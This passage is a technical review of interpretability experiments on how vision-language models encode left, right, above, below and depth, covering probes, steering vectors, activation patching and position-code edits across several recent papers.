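The probe was most accurate for above and below, but the picture made no difference to the model's accuracy on this relation. Amplifying the vertical signal in the hidden states raised the model's accuracy by 21 percentage points with the original picture and by 19 points with a grey one, so the improvement is weak evidence that the method recovered hidden knowledge of the picture.

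Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe detected the model's bias toward answering "above" rather than information from the picture. This explanation is probably incomplete, because a bias that was the same for every question could not help a probe tell "above" from "below". The probe needed something that varied, such as the names of the objects (a lamp is usually above a rug) or the picture itself. Probing hidden states computed from grey pictures would distinguish between these two sources. If the information came from the picture, the model would be encoding the vertical relation without using it.

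In a sweep, the objects and the question are the same in every picture, so a probe cannot infer the ball's position from the wording. The probe could still rely on other visual changes, such as the ball's height in the picture, so it needs the same controls as the curve.

### Does a spatial direction reach the answer?

A probe shows only that information is available, so Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, changed the hidden states and measured the effect on the answer. They asked ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters which quadrant of a photograph an object lay in, with the options lettered A to D. These questions concern an object's place in the picture, which is simpler than the relation between two objects.

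At each layer, Wang and Xu averaged the hidden states at the object's name over photographs in which the object was in the same quadrant. The difference between two such averages gives a direction, for example from top left to bottom right. (Kang and colleagues had extracted spatial directions in a similar way.) They then added this difference to the hidden state *h* at the object's name in photographs that had not contributed to the averages:

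$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{source}})$$

Here *C* is the average for a quadrant, and α sets the strength and is usually 5. They compared the next-token logits of the four letters and measured how often the top letter changed to the target's. They then subtracted the rate for a random direction of the same length to get a net flip rate.

When told to answer with only the letter, every model responded to the shift. The models' highest net flip rates ranged from 8.1% in Gemma-3-27B to 32.5% in Janus-Pro-7B. The effect depended on both the axis and the word. In two controls, shifting along the wrong spatial axis gave net flip rates between −1.8% and 3.1%, and shifting in the right direction at a different word gave −1.7% to 0.6%.

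The headline rates come from shifts with α = 5, which are five times the average difference between quadrants. With α = 1, the net flip rate was at most 5.3% in any model. This small effect is unsurprising, because the original picture can still influence the answer through other tokens.

In the main set of photographs, shifts in the early layers had almost no effect, and the effect peaked between layers 12 and 32. Wang and Xu infer that the models encode position several layers before the encoding can influence the answer. They rely on previous work for evidence of the early encoding. The pattern is less clear in their second set of photographs, where all four models with published layer-by-layer results already had net flip rates of 8.2% to 8.5% at layer 4, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B peaked at layer 8.

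When Wang and Xu changed the instruction to "Let's think step by step.", the highest net flip rate at the object's name fell to 0.6% or less in eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 12.0% and InternVL2.5-8B at 4.2%. But they still read the letters' logits at the next token, where a model with this instruction would normally begin its reasoning. They therefore let three models write out their reasoning and repeated the test just before the answer letter. At layer 16, LLaVA-OneVision's rate rose from 0.2% to 12.5%, while Qwen's fell from 12.0% to 1.1%. For LLaVA, at least, the apparent block seems to have been partly due to the timing of the test.

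The result also depends on which token researchers change. On the second set of photographs, the step-by-step instruction lowered InternVL3-8B's rate to about zero when researchers added the direction at the object's name, but the rate was as high as 14.8% when they added the same direction at the last token of the prompt. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* describes a similar limit of its own interventions. If the answer doesn't change, the experiment has detected no use of one route while the others were intact, but that route might still be able to carry the information.

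### When logits and answers disagree

Results from InternVL3-8B also show why it helps to look beyond the top answer. With the step-by-step instruction, shifting the model's hidden states at layer 16 flipped no answers, but it raised the target letter's logit by 0.421 more than a shift in a random direction did. If the other letters' logits stayed the same, this would multiply the target's odds against them by *e*^0.421, or about 1.52. A target letter with 10% of the four letters' total probability would rise to 14.5%, a change that would be visible in a probability curve but not in a plot of top answers.

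The figure of 0.421 is for the target's logit alone, and if all four logits rose equally, their relative probabilities would not change. A logit difference would avoid this problem. The absence of flips may also be less certain than it seems, because in another experiment in the same paper, with apparently the same settings, this model had a net flip rate of 7% to 10% before any further change.

Janus-Pro shows a different gap, between its next-token predictions and its full answers. When the prompt asked it to look at the picture and describe where the object was before giving a letter, the net flip rate at the next token was 40.3%, the highest for any shift at the object's name. But when Wang and Xu let the model write a full answer, shifting it toward wrong quadrants did not reduce its accuracy, which was 57.5% before the shift and 60.3% after. With the letter-only instruction, accuracy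 was 50.0% before and after. In the other nine models, the same test with that instruction reduced accuracy by 8.9 to 20.6 percentage points.

Wang and Xu suggest that Janus-Pro generates its answers through a pathway that their spatial direction does not reach, but there are simpler possible explanations. With the prompt that asks for a description, the model would probably not write a letter as the next token, so the letters' logits there may not predict its eventual choice well. The layer may also matter, because the test with full answers changed layer 16, while the effect with the letter-only instruction was strongest at layer 12. On the second set of photographs, that effect fell from 31.5% at layer 12 to 0.2% at layer 16.

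InternVL3-8B's answers could stay the same while the probabilities changed, so a researcher who finds the same answer throughout should check the logit difference. In Janus-Pro, even a change large enough to reverse the order of the letters did not affect the written answers, so a researcher who finds a well-shaped curve at the first token should compare it with the model's final written answers.

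### What does a flat curve rule out?

If the logit difference *d* is constant throughout a sweep, the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" for that question does not depend on the ball's position in those scenes. Any encoding of the position in the model has no net effect on that preference. Constant printed answers are not enough to show this, because a strong yes-bias can keep every answer at "Yes" while *d* rises and falls. A flat plot of *p* is not enough either, because *p* can look flat near 0 or 1 even when *d* changes.

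A constant *d* can also result from two tendencies that cancel out. Suppose a model knows exactly where the ball is, but its training data mixed two conventions for "in front of" another ball. Under the reflected convention, *d* would be 2 cos θ, where θ is the deviation angle from the side nearest the camera. Under the translated convention it would be −2 cos θ. If the model gives both equal weight, the result is

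$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(2\cos\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2\cos\theta) = 0$$

at every position. The question "Is the red ball closer to the camera than the blue one?" avoids the clash of conventions and could bring out the information. The same cancellation can happen when a researcher averages curves from different scenes, so it is worth looking at the separate curves before concluding that the model is insensitive.

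A flat Yes/No curve is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode the position, because *d* reflects only one direction in the last token's final hidden state. The evidence would be much stronger if two pictures showing different positions gave every token in the vocabulary the same logit. The full set of logits normally determines that hidden state, so it would be the same for both pictures, though earlier states could still distinguish the positions. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that spatial information in text-only language models was easiest to decode in the middle layers and became much harder to decode toward the final layers.

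Asking other questions about the same pictures is often a better test than using a more powerful probe. Suppose the picture comes before the question, and the curve for "Is the ball to the right of the car?" is flat. If the model can still correctly say which side of the car the ball is on when asked "Where is the ball?", the visual tokens' hidden states must contain the information. If several questions fail to reveal the relation, and probes on the separate patch vectors also fail at every layer, it becomes more plausible that the information is missing, though a different kind of probe might still find it.

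In a sweep, a reversed curve, unlike a flat one, would support the claim that the model's answers depend on the ball's position, even though it would count against the claim that the model answers correctly. In Liao and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right about front and behind only 31.4% of the time with the picture, but 45.1% with a grey one. The model did worse than guessing when it saw the picture, so its answers must depend on something in the picture that is related to depth. The translated convention would reverse answers about front and behind, but it seems unlikely to explain this result, because accuracy was still only 32.7% when Liao and colleagues asked which object was closer to the camera or farther from it.

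## Do interventions inside the model confirm what the curves suggest?

To test whether a model uses the spatial information it encodes to produce its answers, researchers have to change its hidden states and see what happens to the curve. *Mental Rotation or Pattern Matching?* combines this kind of test with a sweep of gradually changing images, in a task where LLaVA-1.5-7B judges whether 3D objects are the same or mirror images.

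The model's decision margin, or how strongly it prefers one answer to the other, changed systematically with the rotation angle, mainly for rotated objects and less so for mirrored ones. The researchers then found a direction in the middle layers along which the hidden states varied with the margin. As they removed more of the states' component along this direction, the curve of margin against angle became flatter.

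Such a removal usually takes the form

$$h \leftarrow h - \beta\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

where *v* is the direction, with length 1, and β runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal). Suppose the margin is 1 + 2*s*, where *s* is the component along *v* and falls from 1 to 0 as the angle grows. The margin then falls from 3 to 1. With β at 0.5, it falls only from 2 to 1, and with β at 1 it stays at 1.

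The flattening suggests that this direction contributes to the curve. But general damage could also flatten the curve by leaving the model unable to compare the objects. The abstract gives no effect sizes and mentions no control, such as removing a random direction, so it is hard to tell how specific the effect was. It would also help to know whether the model could still tell identical objects from mirror images after the removal. The abstract claims only structured spatial processing, not human-like mental rotation.

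A margin can change steadily with the angle without the model representing the angle exactly. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), probes on the hidden states just before the output detected perfectly whether an object had rotated but were much worse at recovering how far. The probes beat the three models' own answers by 17 to 19 points on coarse angles and by at most 1.4 points on exact angles.

### Moving an object without changing the picture

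Kang and colleagues began by looking for the layers and tokens that carry left and right. They used activation patching, inserting some of the hidden states from a run on a photograph's mirror image into the run on the photograph itself. Both runs had the same question, such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?". To score the result, they calculated how much of the mirror image's effect the inserted states reproduced:

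$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

Here *P* is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. If *P* is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the mirror image and 0.3 after the swap, the belief shift is 0.75.

Swapping the states of the visual tokens had a strong effect in early layers and a weaker one in later layers. Swapping the states of all the text tokens had more effect in later layers. When Kang and colleagues swapped only the states of the words for the two objects, "dog" and "cat", swaps in a narrow band of middle layers changed the answer. Location information therefore seems to pass through these words before it reaches the answer.

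They also ran a control in which they changed the photograph's colours instead of mirroring it. The belief shifts ranged from about −20 to 20, which they describe as mostly noise. But the new colours hardly affect the answer, so the denominator of the belief shift is close to 0. If the two photographs gave probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, a swap that lowered the probability to 0.80 would score 10. The raw change in probability would have been easier to interpret. A more convincing control was to swap the same number of other words, which had much less effect.

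Kang and colleagues then extracted the location information as vectors, which they call spatial IDs. They placed pairs of objects in a four-by-four grid on random backgrounds, for a total of 86,400 pictures. For each object, they took the hidden state at its word and subtracted that object's average over all 16 positions, which removes most of what the state carries about the object itself. Averaging the remainders over *N* objects gives the ID for column *i* and row *j*:

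$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi_o(i,j) - \bar{\phi}_o\right]$$

Here φ<sub>o</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the state for object *o* at position (*i*, *j*), and the barred φ<sub>o</sub> is its average over the grid. In the middle layers, the 16 IDs form an approximate grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction.

In the last step, the researchers added the ID for a chosen position to the object's word and subtracted the ID for the mirrored position. On 100 photographs, IDs from the right of the grid made "right" more probable, and IDs from the left made "left" more probable. This is close to a sweep inside the model, because they move the object's encoded position while the picture stays the same.

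They also tried to reverse the answers of 11 models this way. The models' preference reversed on a median of about 64% of the questions, compared with 29.5% when the researchers added random vectors of the same length. The difference is good evidence that the IDs can influence the answer, but the high rate with random vectors suggests that the shifts also disrupted the models.

The size of the shifts may explain this. Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own hidden state. They argue that subtracting the opposing ID corrects the length. But the IDs for mirrored positions should point in opposite horizontal directions, so subtracting one from the other would double the horizontal part instead of cancelling it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether differences of a natural size have the same effect.

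The IDs also help explain mistakes. When LLaVA-1.5-7B and an 11-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered wrongly, the IDs at their object words were less likely to match the objects' true order. Inserting correct IDs into LLaVA's first layer raised its accuracy on synthetic pictures by 13.4%. Inserting them in the middle layers had little effect, although steering had worked best there, and the paper doesn't resolve this discrepancy.

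### Where does the location information come from?

When the picture comes before the question, the object words must get their location information from the visual tokens. The vision encoder may have put that information there, or the language model may have computed it. Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested both possibilities in five open models in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (2026). Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model completes a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is".

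The researchers trained linear probes to read from a square's visual tokens whether it was first, second or third. When they applied the probes to the rest of the picture, they found the same information in the background, in strips that ran through the squares. In a row of squares, for example, the empty patches above and below the left square also encoded "left".

The background affected the answer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Cui and colleagues gave a red square on the left the vectors it would have on the right, and made the opposite change on the other side. Each square kept its colour, so only the location information changed. Changing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but when they changed the whole strips, including the background, the model named the square on the opposite side. This worked even on the encoder's output, before the first layer of the language model,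 so the encoder must have supplied the information.

To test what the language model could do on its own, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's vectors with those of a same-coloured square in the middle of an otherwise empty picture, and the background's vectors with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Changing the squares' tokens alone now reversed the answer, but only in the middle layers. The team concludes that the encoder is the main source of location information and that the language model can partly rebuild that information as a backup.

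Pixtral-12B is an exception. Changing the strips affected its answers only from the eighth to the seventeenth layer of the language model, so the language model seems to compute the order itself. Pixtral was also right only 55% of the time on the squares, perhaps because it lacks a good signal from the encoder. In Gemma-3-4B, changing the encoder's output did not reverse answers about columns of squares.

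Cui and colleagues also separated absolute from relative position. They moved the row so that the same place in the picture held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in the other. A probe trained on both layouts could distinguish the two cases, so the encoder's states must contain more than absolute position. But a probe trained on one layout often failed on the other, which suggests that it relied on absolute position.

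Changing the strips in these pictures produced a mixture of the answers that absolute and relative position would predict. In the language model's backup, the answers followed relative position almost exclusively. In the earlier example, two models produced the same curve, but one of them took a shortcut and ignored the car's position. The encoder carries the absolute position that this shortcut would need, but it also carries relative position, so a model wouldn't have to take the shortcut.

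### Changing only the position code

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* goes one step further back, to the position code that tells the encoder where each patch lies. Apart from this code, the encoder processes a patch in nearly the same way wherever it is. In a picture *W* patches wide, with columns numbered from 0, the researchers gave every patch in column *w* the code for the mirrored column:

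$$w' = W - 1 - w$$

The pixels stay in place, but the encoder processes each patch as if it were on the other side of the image. The researchers compared the model's answers to 383 questions about left and right with its answers when the picture itself was flipped.

| Model | Original answer matches the flipped picture's | Match after mirroring the encoder's code | Answers changed by mirroring positions in the language model |
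|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% | 2.5% |

The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped picture. On similarly selected questions about above and below, mirroring the encoder's columns changed only 3% to 8% of the answers.

Mirroring the language model's own position numbers for the visual tokens made almost no difference. In Qwen2.5-VL, this is weak evidence because the edit barely alters the computation. The same kind of edit is much larger in InternVL3-2B, yet few answers changed. Reversing the order of the visual tokens in each row also had little effect in all three models.

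With only two possible answers, an edit can reverse the model's answer just by disrupting its processing. The researchers therefore tested other orders of the columns' codes on questions for which they could locate both objects. Rearrangements that kept the objects in the same order reversed 19% to 50% of the answers, those that switched the order reversed 60% to 74%, and mirroring the codes reversed 84% to 96%. These ranges also include Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The answers thus tend to follow the order of the objects in the code, but disruption accounts for part of the effect.

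Moving every column's code by half the picture's width reversed 78% to 84% of the answers. This shift is a poor control for disruption because it often swaps the objects' left-right order, as the mirror does. In a picture 36 patches wide, for example, objects in columns 5 and 25 would move to columns 23 and 7. The reversals are therefore not good evidence against a specific effect of the mirror.

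A test with four options (left, right, on and under) is stricter, because a model that the intervention merely disrupted could answer "on" or "under". Mirroring the code turned 72% to 95% of the left-right answers into their opposites. In Qwen3-VL-4B, random rearrangements produced the opposite relation in only 3% to 12% of the answers they changed.

Much of this result follows from the encoder's design, as the paper acknowledges, but the experiment shows how much the answers change with the position code. The effect of the last block was less predictable. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses the position code again in each of its 32 blocks, yet in the 7-billion-parameter model, mirroring the code in the last block alone reversed 72.5% of the answers, compared with 95.4% when it was mirrored in every block.

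### How do two locations become one answer?

To answer a question about the ball and the car, the model has to determine where both objects are and which one to locate. Song and colleagues investigated both parts in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. They ran each model on both versions of the location swaps and role reversals from their behavioural tests, then inserted hidden states from one run into the other at different layers.

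When the objects traded places in the image, inserting the visual tokens' original states in the early layers restored the original answer. Among the question's tokens, the words for the objects had the largest effect in the middle layers, and the last token had the largest effect in the late layers. When the question reversed the objects' roles, inserting the visual tokens' states made no difference, as expected when the image comes before the question.

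Song and colleagues also tested whether the visual tokens supply the location information at the object words. They extracted location IDs from those words, in much the same way as Kang and colleagues, and calculated a comparison score:

$$m = (h_{\text{target}} - h_{\text{reference}}) \cdot v$$

The target is the referent, and the reference is the relatum. Each object's *h* is its hidden state minus the average for objects with the same appearance. The vector *v* points from the ID for "left" to the ID for "right". A positive *m* means the states encode the target as being to the right of the reference. Inserting visual tokens from the picture in which the objects are swapped moved *m* toward its value for that picture and reversed 51% to 69% of the answers, averaged over layers.

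The next experiment swapped the two objects' location IDs directly at the words. At the best layer, this reversed 75.0% of LLaVA's answers, 93.8% of InternVL's and 87.5% of Pixtral's. Random directions of the same length and directions along the wrong axis had much weaker effects.

The exchange moves both objects, so it would change the answer even of a model that used only the target's location. Moving only the reference would better test whether the model compares the two. The behavioural results do suggest a comparison. Five of the ten models in the initial tests answered every question about the synthetic scenes correctly, including the swapped and reversed versions, and some of those scenes had three objects in a row, where a target in the middle can be on either side of the reference.

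To get a direction for an object's role, Song and colleagues averaged the difference between its hidden state when it was the target and when it was the reference. They used two word orders so that the direction would not just encode which object came first. Shifting hidden states against this direction weakened the preference for the correct answer more than random shifts did.

Strengthening the role direction, which the researchers had estimated from synthetic scenes, improved results on photographs. The share of questions answered correctly both before and after a role reversal rose from 70.6% to 73.9% for LLaVA and from 69.1% to 72.3% for Pixtral. InternVL was already at 96.1% and gained only half a point. The gains are modest, but they show that some errors come from losing track of the roles rather than the locations.

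### Do these accounts agree?

The results fit together fairly well as a single route. The position code shapes the encoder's output, the visual tokens carry the objects' locations, the middle layers pass these locations to the object words, and the last token uses them to choose an answer. Kang and colleagues found that a linear function of the position code explained most of the variation in their spatial IDs, which connects the two ends of this route. Song and colleagues also found that strips of visual tokens had more effect than the objects' tokens alone.

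The language model's contribution that Cui and colleagues call secondary is different from the spatial IDs that Kang and colleagues place inside the language model. The secondary contribution is an order that the language model itself computes on the visual tokens, whereas the IDs at the object words may be copies of what the encoder supplied.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* also gives some support to the idea of a backup. When the researchers removed the encoder's code for columns, accuracy on left and right fell to about 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still answered a few questions correctly for both the original and the flipped picture. On those questions, mirroring the positions and the token order in the language model changed about 30% of the answers. This result is only suggestive because each model had fewer than 50 such questions.

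Findings on when the visual tokens stop affecting the answer are harder to reconcile. Kang and colleagues found that the tokens' influence faded after the middle layers, but in Qwen2-VL-7B, Cui and colleagues could still change the answer by intervening on these tokens up to layer 24 of 28. The difference may come from the questions. Once a model has the two locations, it can answer "left" or "right" without anything more from the picture, but to name the colour of the square on the left, it still has to look up the colour.

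Another experiment by Cui and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced the last token's hidden state with one from a run with other colours and a question about the opposite direction. Replacing it before layer 20 had no effect. At layers 20 to 22, the model's answer became the colour in its own picture at the position asked about in the other run. From layer 23 on, the answer was the other run's colour. The last token's hidden state thus seems to encode a position first and a colour only later.

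It is unclear whether the IDs at the object words encode absolute position in the picture or position relative to other objects. In Song and colleagues' scenes, the object labelled "left" was on the left of both the picture and the row. Kang and colleagues averaged over all arrangements of two objects, but an object farther right in the picture is also more often to the right of the other. Repeating the extraction with Cui and colleagues' shifted rows could separate absolute from relative position.

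### Is depth just height in another form?

The evidence for a separate representation of depth is weaker. When Kang and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5-7B with IDs from different rows of the grid, its answers about "in front of" and "behind" changed along with those about "above" and "below". They conclude that the model has no separate way of handling depth.

The experiment supports a link between height and depth in LLaVA but leaves its direction uncertain. According to the text, IDs that favoured "above" also favoured "front", the reverse of the usual association between height and distance. But the text also says that the words "above" and "behind" lie close together among the IDs, while the caption of the same figure pairs "above" with "front".

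*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* found a similar connection in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Mirroring the encoder's code for height changed 43.9% of the answers about which object was closer, while mirroring its code for columns changed 19.7%. Nearly all the answers changed by mirroring the height code named the higher object as closer. Randomly rearranging the rows changed fewer answers, but shifted them in the same direction almost as consistently. The result shows that the model needs an intact height code to use height as a cue for distance, but it doesn't show that reversing the code reverses the cue. The pattern did not recur on a second set of photographs.

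Cui and colleagues tried to correct Qwen2-VL-2B's wrong answers about depth by adding their probes' directions to all the visual tokens of the photographs. For "in front of" and "behind", this corrected 14 of 20 errors, compared with 6 for random directions. They had chosen the strength of the addition on other photographs, so the test is fair, but it is small. It also does not show that the directions represent depth, because adding them could be strengthening the model's representation of height instead.

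Wang and Gao, in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, report a representation of the whole three-dimensional layout. They subtracted from the hidden states what stayed constant about each object across many random scenes, and what remained roughly reproduced the objects' arrangement in space. When they moved an object's state along one axis in small steps, the position a probe decoded from it shifted in proportion. They infer that the model relies on these states to interpret the scene.

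That does not follow from the probe's behaviour. A linear probe computes *u* · *h* plus a constant, where *u* is its vector of weights, so adding *sv* to the state changes the reading by

$$u \cdot (h + sv) - u \cdot h = s\,(u \cdot v)$$

If the probe reads the same layer, the shift is proportional to *s* regardless of how the model uses the state. To link the layout to a curve for "behind", the researchers would have to plot the model's own logit difference against *s*.

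### What do interventions leave open?

Interventions change a hidden state while keeping the picture and question the same, so they provide evidence that curves and probes cannot. Inserting a state tests whether it is enough to change the answer, and removing a direction tests whether the answer depends on it. For left and right, the experiments now provide good evidence that encoded locations help produce the answers. This supports the strongest of the three claims about curves, though under narrower conditions than the curves cover.

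Interventions can create states that no picture would produce. The problem is clearest for long steering vectors, but it also affects more careful edits. To test the backup, Cui and colleagues combined a background from an empty picture with three squares that each carried the middle position. After this edit, Qwen2-VL-2B named the right object only 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the edit did more than remove information. Inserting states from a real picture is safer, but combining them with the rest of the run is still artificial.

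Choosing the strength of an edit after seeing the results can also exaggerate its effect. In Cui and colleagues' main result on photographs, amplifying the probes' directions corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, but they picked the best strength for each question after seeing which ones worked. When they fixed the strength in advance and used new photographs, the probes' directions corrected 22% to 38% of the errors, and random directions corrected up to 19%. Of Gemma's 41 errors on left and right, the probes' directions corrected 9 and random directions corrected 7.

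Most of these methods also look for linear directions, and a single direction cannot capture a full circle. As a ball goes around a car, its sideways position follows cos θ and its depth follows sin θ, so the model needs at least two directions to encode both. Removing the sideways direction should flatten the curve for "right" and leave the curve for "behind" unchanged. If both curves became flat, general damage to the model would be a more likely explanation. Removing any single direction might not erase a nonlinear code.

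Nearly all the models in these experiments are also small, with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and researchers cannot change the hidden states of commercial models that they reach only through an interface. Several analyses include only questions that the model answered correctly, so they describe how a model succeeds, but some of the most puzzling curves come from models that answer "Yes" at every position.

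Most of the experiments also ask the model to choose between "left" and "right" or to name an object or colour, whereas COMFORT asks yes-or-no questions. A location in the model that affects the first kind of answer may not affect the preference for "Yes" over "No" in the same way. Even a change of prompt can determine whether a spatial signal reaches the answer at all.

Apart from the study of mental rotation, none of these experiments follows a full curve. Researchers could do so by running all 36 pictures of the ball and the car and inserting states from the picture at 0° into each of the other runs. Suppose the logit difference is normally

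$$d(\theta) = 3 + 2\cos\theta$$

If the inserted states carry the whole spatial signal, *d* should be 5 at every angle. If they carry half of it, the curve should become

$$d(\theta) = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2\cos\theta) = 4 + \cos\theta$$

which runs from 5 to 3 instead of from 5 to 1. The researchers would have to compare the unnormalised logit differences, since min-max normalisation would hide this change. They could then repeat the test with states from other angles. If the states encode the ball's direction, *d* should follow the angle of the picture they came from, including angles that the researchers did not use to choose the layer and tokens.
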